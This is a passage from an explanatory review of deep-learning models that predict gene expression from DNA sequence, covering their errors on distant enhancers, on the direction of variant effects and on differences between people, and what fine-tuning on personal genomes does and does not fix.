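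The same team compared Enformer with experiments that silence one enhancer at a time in living cells and measure the gene's RNA. They imitated the silencing by shuffling the enhancer's letters in the model's input 25 times and averaging the change in its prediction. Silencing the median confirmed enhancer had changed expression by about 20%, but Enformer's median prediction was about 4%. Its predicted effects also shrank roughly in proportion to the enhancer's distance from the gene, while the measured effects of the confirmed enhancers did not. *An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions* (2026) points out that these experiments can miss small effects. The confirmed enhancers are therefore disproportionately strong ones, which may make the gap look somewhat larger than it is.

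The Enformer paper had given a more favourable impression. Avsec and colleagues scored how much each stretch of DNA contributed to the model's predictions for several genes, and found that the scores highlighted enhancers more than 20,000 letters away. The two findings are compatible, because the model can respond to a distant enhancer and still give it far too little weight.

Karollus and colleagues suggest that models give distant sequences little weight because doing so keeps their average error low. Most known strong regulatory elements lie near the genes they control, while sequences that merely resemble enhancers are spread evenly at all distances, so the ratio of false candidates to real ones rises with distance from the gene.

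This could also produce errors of direction. If the variant that matters sits in a distant enhancer and receives almost no predicted effect, the small effects of harmless variants near the gene's start will determine how the model ranks people. Whether that ranking is correct or reversed then depends on which DNA letters people happen to inherit together. But this can't be the whole explanation, because genes whose best eQTL lies close to the start often have negative correlations too. Huang and colleagues therefore treat distant regulation and direction of effect as two separate problems.

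Distance has since become less of a problem. Avsec and colleagues report that AlphaGenome's million-letter window covers 465 of 471 confirmed enhancer–gene pairs. AlphaGenome was better than Borzoi at linking enhancers to their genes, particularly when the two were more than 10,000 letters apart. Both models still underestimated the effects of very distant enhancers, and AlphaGenome's developers list elements more than 100,000 letters away as an unsolved problem.

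### Different models, and five copies of one

Huang and colleagues compared their four models gene by gene and found that the models often disagreed, whereas they should tend to make the same mistakes if some genes were simply hard to get right. For *SNHG5*, Enformer, Basenji2 and ExPecto all had strongly negative correlations across people, while Xpresso's was positive. Across all genes, the models were more alike in the size of their correlations than in the sign. When two models' correlations are plotted against each other, the genes cluster along two diagonals, one where the correlations are equal and one where they are equal and opposite.

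Huang and colleagues infer that the models identify important variants but don't reliably predict the direction of their effects, and that the negative scores come more from noise in the predicted effects than from anything peculiar to the genes. The first inference needs caution because two models can have correlations of similar size without having found the same variant. When a strong eQTL has many linked neighbours, a model that picks any of them will make predictions that correlate strongly with expression, either positively or negatively.

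Some of the same researchers tested this with a single model design. In *Characterizing uncertainty in predictions of genomic sequence-to-activity models*, Bajwa, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of Basenji2 on the same data with the same settings. They changed only the random seed, which set the starting weights, the order of the training examples and the units temporarily switched off during training. On reference sequences outside the training set, the copies made nearly the same predictions. The median correlation between two of them was above 0.9 for every type of experiment.

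On variants they were not. The team asked each copy whether a fine-mapped eQTL raises or lowers expression.

| Predicted direction for fine-mapped eQTLs | Share |
|---|---|
| All five copies correct | 29% |
| All five copies wrong | 16% |
| Copies differ | 55% |

Five coin tosses all come out the same only one time in 16, so agreement on 45% of the variants is well above chance. But about a third of the unanimous answers were wrong, and those shared errors must have some cause other than the random seed.

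On the personal genomes from Huang and colleagues' study, the sign of the cross-individual correlation differed between copies for 2,181 of the 3,259 genes (67%). The correlations were again more alike in size than in sign. Retraining a single architecture is therefore enough to reproduce the pattern that Huang and colleagues saw. For an individual gene, whether the model ranks people correctly or backwards can depend on the random seed.

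Bajwa and colleagues then identified the drivers in the 100 genes where the copies differed most and the 100 where they differed least. In the stable genes, all five copies often had the same drivers. In the unstable genes, a driver tended to appear in only one copy, and when several copies did share a driver, they were more likely than in stable genes to give it opposite signs. The copies were therefore unreliable at identifying which variants matter as well as the direction of their effects, which weakens the view that the models find the right variants and get only the direction wrong.

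Sasse and colleagues found that averaging Enformer's output over shifted windows and both strands left the sign of most of the significant correlations unchanged. But this check used a single trained network, and a network can consistently give the same wrong answer even when a retrained copy gives the opposite one.

Averaging the five Basenji2 copies hardly improved the results on personal genomes. AlphaGenome's developers had more success with a related technique, distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the predictions of several others. They trained this network on randomly mutated sequences as well as natural ones, and its score for the direction of eQTL effects fell by 0.06 when they left the mutations out. Training on mutated DNA may matter more here than averaging, because even distillation from a single network improved the predicted directions.

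### How far to trust an attribution

In silico mutagenesis is one of many attribution methods, which score each input letter by its importance to a prediction. Researchers often read these scores as evidence of the biology a model has learned. In *Position*, a paper against relying on anecdotes in this field, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) surveyed 3,575 publications that used these or related methods. They used a language model to extract the details and checked 100 papers by hand, finding 98% agreement. Of the publications, 86% used a single method, and most reported one to three cases in which the explanation matched known biology. Researchers seldom reported how many other cases they had examined.

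Zhou and colleagues then trained three genomic networks to predict where five proteins bind and applied five attribution methods to each, including in silico mutagenesis. Methods that measure the same thing should rank the letters of a sequence similarly, but the average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. The highest-scoring stretch of DNA matched the known binding site reasonably well for CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif. It almost always missed the site for SP1, whose motif sits in DNA rich in G and C, and for TBP, whose motif sits in DNA rich in A and T.

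SP1 also appears in the Enformer paper's *NLRC5* example, where mutagenesis showed a variant altering an SP1 motif. The new test's results show why one well-chosen example is weak evidence, though they don't refute that interpretation of the variant, because the test used different networks.

The driver analysis is more reliable than most attributions because in silico mutagenesis directly computes how Enformer's prediction changes when a particular letter changes, which is what the analysis is meant to measure. Mutagenesis was also among the better methods when Zhou and colleagues tested whether high-scoring letters really mattered to the network. The finding that most drivers lie outside coherent motifs is less certain, because it depends on inferring from a pattern of scores whether a binding site is present.

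Such a reading can miss sites that matter. When a sequence contains several interchangeable binding sites, disrupting one may leave the prediction unchanged. *Deep Learning for Elucidating Modifications to RNA* (2024) describes this problem for proteins that bind RNA. A site's predicted effect can also depend on the surrounding sequence. The AlphaGenome paper examines a small insertion that switches on the cancer gene *TAL1*. In the reference sequence, no single-letter change within 40 letters of the insertion site affected the predicted expression of *TAL1*. With the insertion present, mutagenesis revealed a new motif at the site and a second one nearby that was already in the reference sequence but had no predicted effect there.

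Scores also vary between trained copies of a model. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (2025) compared the scores of single variants across ten independently trained networks and found that the standard deviation was typically around 40% of the mean.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least three methods of different kinds, comparing them with random scores, and reporting results for every test sequence. For the strongest evidence, they recommend that researchers choose sites across the whole range of scores, register the choice in advance, and test those sites in the laboratory. Fewer than 3% of the publications they surveyed had tested an explanation in the laboratory.

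## Tests on single mutations and designed sequences

An effect-level test compares the predicted and measured effects of a specified change in the DNA, often to a single letter. AlphaGenome and other recent models do fairly well on many of these tests, which makes their modest results on real people more puzzling.

### Where the measured effects come from

Many of the published scores for gene expression come from fine-mapped eQTLs. The RNA comes from human tissue and the variants sit in their natural place in the genome, so the test resembles how geneticists want to use the models. But Kathail and colleagues point out that errors in fine-mapping lower the best score any model could reach. The variants are also a selected group, because an association study can detect only variants that are fairly common among the people it sampled, and it detects strong effects more easily than weak ones.

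A model's score for telling causal variants from harmless ones also depends on which harmless variants the testers choose. Kathail and colleagues warn that when these come from stretches of DNA with no function, a model can score well by recognising functional stretches, even if it cannot tell which letters in them matter.

Reporter assays avoid the linkage problem but test DNA outside its chromosome. The fragments in one large data set are only 189 to 200 letters long, which leaves out distant enhancers and the normal packaging of the DNA. A model could correctly predict a mutation's effect in the fragment but not in the genome.

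Experiments that edit or silence DNA inside living cells intervene on it in its natural surroundings, but Gayoso and colleagues note that they reach only a limited set of sites, in cell types that are easy to work with. The AlphaGenome paper mentions a set of 471 confirmed enhancer–gene pairs, while its main comparison of predicted and measured eQTL effects has 17,675 entries.

### AlphaGenome on known variants

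Avsec and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (auROC) to score AlphaGenome's predicted directions on fine-mapped GTEx eQTLs. The auROC is the probability that the model's predicted change is higher for a randomly chosen variant that raises expression than for a randomly chosen variant that lowers it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose the model predicts changes of +3, +1 and −1 for three variants that raise expression, and 0 and −2 for two that lower it. Matching each variant that raises expression with each that lowers it gives six pairs. Only the pair with predictions of −1 and 0 is in the wrong order, so the auROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

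AlphaGenome's average auROC over tissues was 0.80 and Borzoi's was 0.75, so AlphaGenome put about one pair in five in the wrong order and Borzoi about one in four. The auROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a value of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the predicted directions are correct. Subtracting 10 from every prediction in the example would make them all negative without changing the auROC.

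The difference between the two models is larger among their confident predictions. Avsec and colleagues discarded the variants with the smallest predicted effects, raising the cutoff until the model predicted the correct direction for 90% of those remaining. This left 41% of the eQTLs for AlphaGenome and 19% for Borzoi. Users can filter predictions this way because they can see the size of a predicted effect without knowing the right answer. Google DeepMind (2026) has since released AlphaGenome Atlas, which contains thousands of predicted molecular effects for each variant, and its users need a way to tell which predictions they can trust.

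The team also applied a looser cutoff, set for 80% accuracy, to variants associated with diseases and other traits. These variants came from 18,537 groups of linked variants, each group likely to contain a causal one. AlphaGenome confidently predicted a direction for at least one variant in 49% of the groups, but that variant may not be the causal one. When the team weighted the predictions by each variant's probability of being causal, the share fell to 11%.

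AlphaGenome was much better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Across the 17,675 eQTLs, the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.50. When the team compared only the absolute sizes of the effects, the correlation was 0.10.

A short calculation shows how both figures can be true. Suppose half the variants raise expression and half lower it, with similar ranges of sizes, and a model predicts the direction correctly for a share a of them. If its predicted sizes are unrelated to the real ones, and it makes errors of direction equally often at all sizes, its signed Spearman correlation will be about

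0.75 × (2a − 1)

A model that got every direction right and guessed every size would therefore score 0.75. A model that guessed every size but got only about 83% of the directions right would score 0.50, so nearly all of AlphaGenome's 0.50 could come from predicting direction.

The correlation of 0.10 probably understates how well AlphaGenome predicts effect sizes in general. The selected eQTLs mostly have clear effects, so their sizes vary less than those of all variants, and a narrower range lowers the correlation. Measurement error in the eQTL studies lowers it too. But a good prediction for a person requires adding up many effects, so their relative sizes matter.

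AlphaGenome improved less at finding the causal variant. Its raw scores separated fine-mapped eQTLs from other variants at similar distances from the gene with an auROC of 0.68, comparable to Borzoi's. A random forest trained on AlphaGenome's scores for several kinds of measurement raised the auROC to 0.75, while the best earlier result was 0.71.

Its predictions are better for DNA accessibility. For one set of variants that affect accessibility, the signed and unsigned Pearson correlations between predicted and measured effects were 0.74 and 0.45, compared with 0.39 and 0.20 for the eQTLs. A variant usually affects accessibility in its immediate surroundings, so the model doesn't have to predict which gene the variant influences and by how much. Kathail and colleagues report that ChromBPNet, a network that takes only about 2,000 letters of DNA as input, predicts effects on accessibility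 about as well as Enformer does with 200,000.

Avsec and colleagues tested variants that fine-mapping had already identified as having an effect, so their results don't necessarily conflict with the average correlation of only 0.168 that Li and colleagues found when they compared AlphaGenome's accessibility predictions with measurements across people. At an ordinary site, people may differ in accessibility mostly for reasons other than their DNA, and the model also has to avoid predicting effects for variants that have none.

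AlphaGenome's lead over earlier models was also small on CAGI5, a reporter test for which researchers had mutated regulatory sequences letter by letter. Its accessibility predictions for the matching cell type correlated with the measured effects at 0.57, about the same as those of ChromBPNet and a group of Borzoi networks. The correlation rose to 0.65 when the team fitted a formula that combined AlphaGenome's predictions for many cell types and kinds of measurement.

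A single network distilled from 64 others performed about as well as the average of four separately trained networks, and sometimes better. It takes less than a second per variant on a modern GPU. The 64 networks were trained on the whole reference genome, so the variant tests include genes whose reference sequence and average expression the model had already fitted, although it was not trained on the measured effects of the variants.

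Gayoso and colleagues compared AlphaGenome 2 with the first AlphaGenome, fine-tuned on single-cell data, at finding causal single-cell eQTLs in data from TenK10K, a study of immune cells. At 90% precision, meaning that 90% of the variants a model picked were causal, AlphaGenome 2 found 30% of the causal variants and the first AlphaGenome found 16%.

Precision also depends on how many harmless variants the test includes. Suppose a test has 100 causal and 100 harmless variants, and a model picks 30 of the causal ones and 3 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 30/33, or 91%. If the test had 10,000 harmless variants and the model still picked 3% of them, it would pick 300, and its precision would fall to 30/330, or 9%. In most stretches of the genome, harmless variants greatly outnumber causal ones, so a user should not expect 90% of the model's picks to be correct there.

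### Differences between cells and pairs of mutations

A model's accuracy on average effects can hide its errors about a particular cell type. *BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reporter data on 128 regulatory sequences from an earlier study, which had measured the same single-letter mutations in two human cell lines, HepG2 from a liver cancer and K562 from a leukaemia. AlphaGenome's predictions correlated at 0.532 with a mutation's average effect in the two lines, but at only 0.398 with the difference in effect between them. For NTv3, a model trained first to fill in hidden DNA letters and then to predict laboratory measurements, the correlations were 0.492 and 0.256.

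Measurement error accounts for part of the drop. Subtracting one effect from another removes what the two cell lines share but keeps the errors of both measurements. Bjerregaard and colleagues therefore compared repeat measurements of the difference and found a correlation of about 0.6. A model could score higher than this. If two repeats have independent errors of similar size and a correlation of r, a perfect prediction of the true value would have a correlation of √r with either one, which is about 0.77 for r = 0.6. Measurement error alone therefore does not explain AlphaGenome's 0.398.

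The results for pairs of mutations show a larger gap. These tests concern splicing, in which a cell cuts pieces out of an RNA copy and joins the rest. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the effects of two mutations on their own and Δ₁₂ their effect together. Their interaction is

I = Δ₁₂ − Δ₁ − Δ₂

It is zero when the two effects simply add up.

Bjerregaard and colleagues used one splicing data set to fit a linear formula to NTv3's internal representations, then applied the formula to another data set with single and double mutations in 110 genes. Its predictions correlated at 0.409 with the effects of single mutations and 0.500 with those of double mutations, but only 0.046 with the interactions between mutations. Repeat measurements of the interactions correlated at 0.171, because each interaction combines the errors of three measurements. By the same square-root rule, a perfect model could still reach about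 0.41.

The good score on double mutations hardly depended on interactions between the mutations. Replacing each predicted double effect with the sum of the two predicted single effects lowered the correlation only from 0.500 to 0.493. A benchmark that reported only the combined effects would therefore give almost the same score to a model that ignored interactions.

AlphaGenome did better on a related test, which used reporter data to measure how a mutation's effect changes when one other letter in the sequence is different. Its predictions of this change had a correlation of 0.260 with the measurements, compared with 0.181 for Enformer. Predicting the changes in one cell line from those measured in the other gave a correlation of 0.421. The models did best when the mutation and the other letter were within ten positions of each other.

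Failing to capture interactions between variants may matter less for predicting differences between people than expected from these low scores. The variants near a gene are often thousands of DNA letters apart, and PrediXcan, which doesn't model interactions, predicts people's gene expression much better than the neural networks do.

Bjerregaard and colleagues also tested models that learn from DNA sequences alone, such as Evo 2, which learns to predict the next letter in the genomes of many species. When the team hid a letter in the reporter sequences, Evo 2 gave the highest probability to the original one 55% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team also calculated how much each mutation changed the probability that Evo 2 assigned to the sequence. These scores had a correlation of only 0.045 with the mutations' measured effects on RNA. Another model, CENO, restored more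 letters (62%) but had a lower correlation, 0.029.

The probability of a letter contains little information about whether a mutation raises or lowers expression. A letter may be common at some position because evolution removed the alternatives, but those alternatives could have been harmful by raising expression or by lowering it. Evo 2's internal representations contain somewhat more information about direction. A linear formula fitted to them reached 0.367 on splicing mutations in new genes, but a formula based on counts of short letter patterns reached 0.318. AlphaGenome's representations gave 0.650, and SpliceAI, a specialised network from 2019, scored 0.674. The correlation between repeat measurements was 0.809.

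Training on laboratory measurements raised the score of the 650-million-parameter version of NTv3 on the same splicing test from 0.187 to 0.564. The measurements came mostly from natural DNA rather than mutated sequences, so a model can learn something about the effects of mutations without many examples of them.

The benchmark also includes tasks in which a model chooses a mutation. In one, the mutation should raise expression in one cell line without changing it in the other. The score is the measured increase in the first line minus the absolute change in the second, on a scale where 1 is a doubling of expression. AlphaGenome's choices scored 0.384 on average, while making no edit would score 0. When the team chose mutations by their measured effects in some of the repeats and scored them on the others, the average was 0.962. AlphaGenome's predictions were therefore useful, but the same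 set contained much better mutations than the ones it chose.

### Rearranged DNA

Single-letter changes leave almost all of a sequence as it is in the reference genome. *Iterative improvement of deep learning models using synthetic regulatory genomics* (2025) describes a harder test of Enformer, on long pieces of DNA that researchers built and inserted into living mouse cells. The main experiments concern *Sox2*, a gene that stem cells need. Its activity in these cells depends on a control region of 43,000 letters at some distance from the gene. In 70 constructs, the researchers replaced this region with versions that had parts deleted, duplicated, reordered or reversed.

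The team added an output layer to Enformer for mouse stem cells, but its predictions of *Sox2* expression did not correlate with the measurements. Deleting the entire control region should switch the gene off, and the model did not predict even this effect. It predicted accessibility much better, and the sum of the predicted accessibility of the region's main elements correlated well with measured expression. The same approach worked for 17 arrangements of a haemoglobin gene's enhancers.

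Enformer did best on constructs that resembled the reference genome, such as those with a single deletion, and worse when the order or orientation of the elements changed. In living cells, two neighbouring elements in the control region strengthen each other, so they are more active together than the sum of their separate activities. But Enformer predicted that deletions in one would not affect the accessibility of the other.

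The team also tested a human gene sequence of about 100,000 letters written backwards. The reversal keeps the proportions of the letters but destroys nearly all the protein binding sites. None of this DNA was accessible in the cells, but Enformer predicted above-background accessibility throughout it. This broad predicted signal disappeared in a version without any C followed by a G. In the natural genome, this pair of letters is common around many active promoters. The model may therefore have relied on the frequency of the pair, a shortcut that works on natural DNA because the pair and the binding sites tend to occur together.

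The choice of surrounding DNA can change the result of such a test. In real cells, the control region activates *Sox2* less when it is farther from the gene. When the team moved it away in steps of 10,000 letters in Enformer's input, the predictions hardly changed. An earlier study had found that Enformer's predictions fall steeply as an enhancer is moved farther from a gene. The team reproduced that finding for 74 enhancers placed in shuffled natural DNA, but for many of them the fall largely disappeared in artificial DNA with a lower proportion of G and C.

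The team fine-tuned Enformer on the 70 *Sox2* constructs and tested it on 86 others from a later study. Its errors fell, and on the first set the improvement was clearest for reordered and reversed elements. The fine-tuned model also predicted fewer false accessible sites elsewhere in the mouse genome, but its predictions of the effect of distance did not improve. Most of the new test constructs still contained pieces of the *Sox2* region, so the experiment gives limited evidence about unrelated genes.

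### From one variant to a whole person

A model can predict the direction of every known eQTL correctly and still rank people in the reverse order of their actual gene expression. Suppose one variant near a gene raises expression by 1 unit per copy, and a second variant has no effect. A model predicts +0.3 for the first and −0.6 for the second. It passes a direction test on fine-mapped eQTLs because the test includes only the first variant, whose direction it predicts correctly.

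Now use the same model to compare people, and suppose each variant is present on half of all chromosomes. If people inherit the two variants independently, the predictions have a correlation of 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.6²), or about 0.45, with the inherited part of expression. But if the numbers of copies that people carry of the two variants have a correlation of 0.8, the correlation becomes

(0.3 − 0.6 × 0.8) / √(0.3² + 0.6² − 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ −0.45

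The effect falsely predicted for the harmless variant is now larger than the effect correctly predicted for the causal one. This error doesn't lower a model's score in direction tests on eQTLs, but it does in tests of whether the model can tell causal variants from harmless ones. On those tests, AlphaGenome's raw scores were no better than Borzoi's.

A geneticist studying single variants can also ignore those with small predicted effects, as Avsec and colleagues did to reach 90% accuracy. But a prediction for a person has to include every variant in the window, even where the model is unreliable.

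Finally, a model can do well on average over thousands of variants and still get many individual genes wrong. Sasse and colleagues found that one or a few variants often determine how Enformer ranks people for a given gene. If each gene's ranking depended on a single causal variant and a model got 80% of the directions of effect right, a fifth of the genes would have negative correlations. If the correlations were also similar in size across genes, their average would be 60% (0.8 − 0.2) of what it would be with every direction correct. AlphaGenome's results on GTEx donors, where 72% of the correlations were positive, are roughly what one would expect from a model that usually gets the direction right but still often gets it wrong.

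## Retraining on personal genomes

Enformer may fail to predict differences in gene expression between people because it was never trained on two people's versions of the same gene. If so, further training on many people's DNA, paired with their RNA data, should fix the problem. Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested this hypothesis in *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*, and several other teams have run similar experiments.

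Missing variation can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGenome did much better than Enformer in Shen's test, and neither had trained on personal genomes. But AlphaGenome still did worse than simple methods that learn from individuals, so there was good reason to try retraining on personal genomes.

### New people and new genes

Researchers can test a retrained model on unseen data by holding out either some of the people or some of the genes from training.

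Suppose that among 300 people in the training data, those with a T at some position near gene A have less RNA from that gene than those with a C. A network can learn this association and apply it to a new person without learning whether the T disrupts a binding site or merely tends to accompany another variant that does. If the new person comes from the same population, the prediction will usually be accurate either way.

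The association does not help the network at gene B, which is on another chromosome, because people's genomes differ at other positions there. The network can predict how gene B's expression differs between people only if it has learned something more general, such as which protein binds the altered motif and whether that protein raises or lowers expression.

Rastogi and colleagues argue that a model that predicts well at new genes should also predict the effects of new variants at familiar genes, including rare mutations and mutations that a child has but neither parent carries. Such mutations often have large effects, but PrediXcan and similar linear methods have no weights for them. A neural network that improves only for variants it has already seen loses much of its advantage over these methods.

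### Training on the difference between two people

Rastogi and colleagues fine-tuned Enformer on the Geuvadis cell lines from the same 421 people that Huang and colleagues studied. To save computation, they shortened the input to 49,152 letters, a quarter of Enformer's window. This lost little useful information, since linear models restricted to the same stretch kept over 95% of their accuracy.

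The researchers chose three groups of genes with a known eQTL, such that no two groups shared a chromosome. They trained one model on the first two groups together.

| Genes | People used for training and tuning | People used for the test |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 344 from all five populations | 77 others from the same populations |
| 200 | 344 of European ancestry | 77 Yoruba |
| 670 | None | All 421 |

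The usual way to train would be to give the network one person's sequence at a time and penalise the error in the predicted expression. Rastogi and colleagues got better results by giving it two people's sequences for the same gene and penalising the error in the predicted difference:

loss = [(z₂ − z₁) − (ẑ₂ − ẑ₁)]²

Here z is a person's measured expression, in standard deviations above or below the gene's average, and ẑ is the prediction. Suppose the measured values are −0.5 and 1.0, a difference of 1.5, and the model predicts 2.0 and 3.0. Both predictions are much too high, but the predicted difference is 1.0, so the loss is only (1.5 − 1.0)² = 0.25. A model that predicted the same value for both people would have a loss of 2.25, and one that predicted 3.0 and 2.0, reversing their order, 6.25. The effect of everything the two sequences share cancels out, so the network can reduce the loss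 only by adjusting its response to the few letters that differ.

For new people at genes seen in training, fine-tuning raised the average cross-individual correlation from 0.06 for the original Enformer to 0.28. Training on one person at a time gave 0.23. Linear formulas fitted to the same people also reached 0.28, and earlier work suggests that such formulas predict nearly as well as heritability allows. By this measure, on which these models had done poorly in 2023, fine-tuning had largely solved the problem.

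When the training set was European and the new people were Yoruba, the average was only 0.17. Linkage disequilibrium could explain this. Suppose variant A alone affects a gene, but a model attributes the whole effect to a neighbouring variant, B. Its predictions' correlation with the inherited part of expression then equals the correlation between people's numbers of copies of A and B. If that correlation is 0.9 among Europeans and 0.3 among Yoruba, the model is only a third as accurate for Yoruba as for Europeans, whereas a model that attributed the effect to A would be equally accurate for both.

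Yoruba participants also carry many variants that the European training set lacks. But the share of such variants at a gene was only weakly correlated with the model's performance on that gene (−0.14), and Rastogi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was that the model identified causal variants poorly. The figures 0.28 and 0.17 come from different sets of genes, so part of the gap could be chance. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training on 50 Europeans and testing on both Europeans and Yoruba at the same 200 genes. They also found that training on individuals' genomes helped less for the Yoruba, and that the gap tended to be larger for genes where linkage patterns differed between the two populations.

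On the 670 new genes, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the original Enformer or slightly worse, and many genes still had negative correlations. For a given gene, the original and fine-tuned models' correlations were more similar in size than in sign. Earlier studies had found the same pattern across different models and retrained copies. Training on more people raised scores on the genes used in training, with diminishing returns, but did not improve scores on new genes.

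### What fine-tuning changed

To find which parts of the network had to change, Rastogi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning while keeping the weights fixed in the convolutional layers, the transformer layers, or both. Performance at familiar genes fell only slightly in each case.

The team infers that fine-tuning mostly adjusts the last two layers, which convert the network's internal representation of the sequence into a prediction. The experiment shows only that adjusting those layers is enough to produce the gain, since the earlier layers may still have changed in runs where they weren't frozen. But it suggests why the gain did not carry over to new genes. A network can improve its score at 400 genes by reweighting features it already has, without learning more about what a motif does.

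The team also tried adding more variation to the training by alternating the personal genomes with reporter-assay data on more than 200,000 variants associated with human traits. The variants were measured in five cell types, including a cell line like those in Geuvadis. For each variant, the network had to predict the difference in activity between two 200-letter sequences. This did not improve performance at new genes or at familiar ones. The result leaves open whether an equally large set of edits inside chromosomes would help.

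Forgetting seems unlikely to explain the problem, although fine-tuning can overwrite what a network learned earlier. The fine-tuned models were only slightly worse at Enformer's original tasks, and mixing Enformer's original training data back in did not help either.

Earlier training did matter for the familiar genes, because the same network did much worse when the team started from random weights instead of Enformer's. The fine-tuned model was also better than the linear formulas at separating likely causal eQTLs from unlikely ones, and the variants that most influenced its predictions were more often at sites where proteins bind DNA in these cells. It therefore does more than reproduce associations. When several linked variants could explain a difference between people, what Enformer had already learned about regulatory DNA seems to help the fine-tuned model choose among them.

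The retrained network otherwise behaved much like a linear formula, as the original Enformer had. Adding up the variants' separate effects predicted differences between people about as well as the full network did. Variants found on fewer than 5% of the training chromosomes contributed little.

### Better agreement, and 11,000 genes

Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, reached similar conclusions with different data. Their Variformer is Enformer with a new output layer, fine-tuned on the genomes and blood RNA of GTEx donors. Half of its loss penalises errors in each person's expression, and half errors in the differences between people. The team first trained a separate network for each of 301 genes, which took about 30 minutes per gene, and tested each network on people left out of training.

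Variformer did about as well as an elastic net fitted to the same people. Fine-tuning on the same expression data with only the reference sequence as input did not produce a similar improvement, so the gain depended on training with people's variants. The gain also held up in a second group of people, as networks trained on brain tissue from the Rush University studies predicted expression well in the brains of GTEx donors.

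The clearest change was in the direction of the predicted effects. Drusinsky and colleagues compared the sign of each variant's predicted effect with its sign in the elastic net. The signs matched for 60.2% of the variants with the original Enformer and 97.4% with Variformer.

The 97.4% figure measures how often Variformer and the elastic net agreed on the direction of a variant's effect, not how often Variformer was right. The comparison covers only the 42 genes that Variformer predicted best, and only variants that the elastic net gave some weight. The elastic net was also trained on the same people, and it may give weight to a variant that has no effect itself because a neighbouring variant is causal. The high agreement shows that Variformer learned the associations in the training population, but not how many of its predicted directions would hold if someone edited those variants in a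 cell.

There is separate evidence that Variformer got better at finding causal variants, but it comes from genes on which the model had trained. On fine-mapped blood eQTLs at the same 42 genes, Variformer's average auROC was 0.737, compared with 0.611 for Enformer and 0.707 for a linear method that gives every variant a weight.

To test for transfer, Drusinsky and colleagues trained one Variformer on all 301 genes together and applied it to 100 genes that neither it nor Enformer had trained on. They chose test genes whose expression an elastic net could predict well, so there was variation that a good model could explain. The joint model explained about as much of the variation between people as the original Enformer did, and far less than networks trained directly on those genes.

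To test whether 301 genes were too few to reveal general rules, the team trained on 11,429 genes, more than half of all human protein-coding genes, which took seven days on eight H100 GPUs. Performance on new genes did not improve. Using Enformer's full window as input did not help, nor did using performance on unseen genes to decide when to stop training.

Drusinsky and colleagues suggest two explanations. Variformer may give more weight to a motif because changing it matters at one gene, even though the same change has little or the opposite effect at another. There may also still be too little data. For many of the 11,429 genes, nearby inherited variants explain hardly any of the differences between people, so the model can learn little from those genes.

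The second explanation is stronger than the size of these data sets suggests, because the hundreds of people in them mostly carry the same common variants and so are not independent examples. If each of Rastogi and colleagues' 400 training genes had five variants with a visible effect, the experiment would contain about 2,000 examples of what a change in DNA does. Adding another hundred people would make the effects of those variants clearer but would add few new variants.

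### The same split in other models

Spiro and colleagues replaced Enformer with SAGE-net, a small convolutional network that they trained on gene expression data from brain tissue in the Rush University studies. It takes the reference sequence and a person's two versions of it, and separately predicts the gene's average expression and the person's difference from that average. The team compared it with a version trained only on the reference genome.

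At 734 familiar genes, the personal version predicted expression in new people about as well as PrediXcan. It also corrected one of the failures from 2023. Its predictions for *GSTM3*, which Enformer had predicted backwards, correlated positively with measured expression. In silico mutagenesis near the fine-mapped causal variant revealed a motif that lowers expression and matches the protein HLF. The variant disrupts this motif, which neither Enformer nor the reference-only version had detected.

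The network may have discovered a mechanism for *GSTM3*. However, training on personal genomes brought no improvement at 116 new genes, and changing the loss function, input length, architecture and starting weights made no difference. If the network had learned many such rules in a general form, they should have helped at those genes too.

Two other results from SAGE-net suggest that the network did not learn rules shared across genes. With each pass through the personal data, it got worse at predicting the average expression of new genes, which it had previously done well. And when Spiro and colleagues trained on more genes, performance on the original ones fell, even in a larger network. If the network had been learning shared rules, the extra genes should have helped.

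Li and colleagues tested whether DNA language models such as Evo 2 would be a better starting point. They trained a small network called xDecoder on the internal representations of three language models and two sequence-to-expression models, using data from only 50 people. On genes seen in training, the best version used the language model Caduceus and reached an average correlation of 0.194 across new people, compared with 0.153 for the best version built on a sequence-to-expression model. On *HLA-DQA1*, the immune gene for which AlphaGenome's correlation was negative, the Caduceus version reached 0.74.

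No version was reliable on 287 new genes. The Caduceus version's scores stayed near zero even when the team trained it on genomes from 250 people instead of 50. AlphaGenome's weights were not publicly available for retraining at the time, so its modest scores in the same study don't show how training on personal genomes would affect a model of that size.

A much simpler experiment shows how little a model needs in order to improve at familiar genes. Bjerregaard and colleagues, in an appendix to BEND 2.0, fitted linear formulas directly to the letters of personal DNA from 729 people, at 557 genes on chromosome 22. As a control, they repeated the fit after shuffling whole genotypes among people of the same population, so that each person's RNA went with someone else's DNA. They defined the gain from personal DNA as

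gain = correlation with the correct DNA − correlation with shuffled DNA

For people who were not in the training data, at genes that were, the gain was 0.062 with 8,000 letters of DNA around each gene's start and 0.036 with 1,000. In regions of the chromosome that were not in the training data, the gain was practically zero.

Such a formula gives each letter at each position a fixed weight, so it cannot represent a motif, which is a combination of letters that can occur anywhere. For this reason, it should not be expected to work in new regions, but its predictions for new people still improve. A higher cross-individual correlation at familiar genes is therefore not evidence that a model has learned how regulation works, because a model that cannot learn this can improve in the same way.

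### Local signals that do transfer

A network trained on personal genomes can generalize to new regions when it predicts something simpler than gene expression. Spiro and colleagues also trained SAGE-net on DNA methylation, small chemical tags that cells attach to DNA. The version trained on the reference genome predicted differences between regions with a correlation of 0.82, but again it often got the direction of differences between people wrong. Training on personal genomes improved predictions for new people in new regions, especially when the team used more training regions, up to 100,000.

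Methylation at a site depends mostly on nearby DNA, and the team needed only 10,000 letters of input. The genome also has far more methylation sites to learn from than genes. The experiment doesn't separate these two advantages, so we can't tell from it whether predictions of expression would also transfer if the genome had 100,000 suitable genes.

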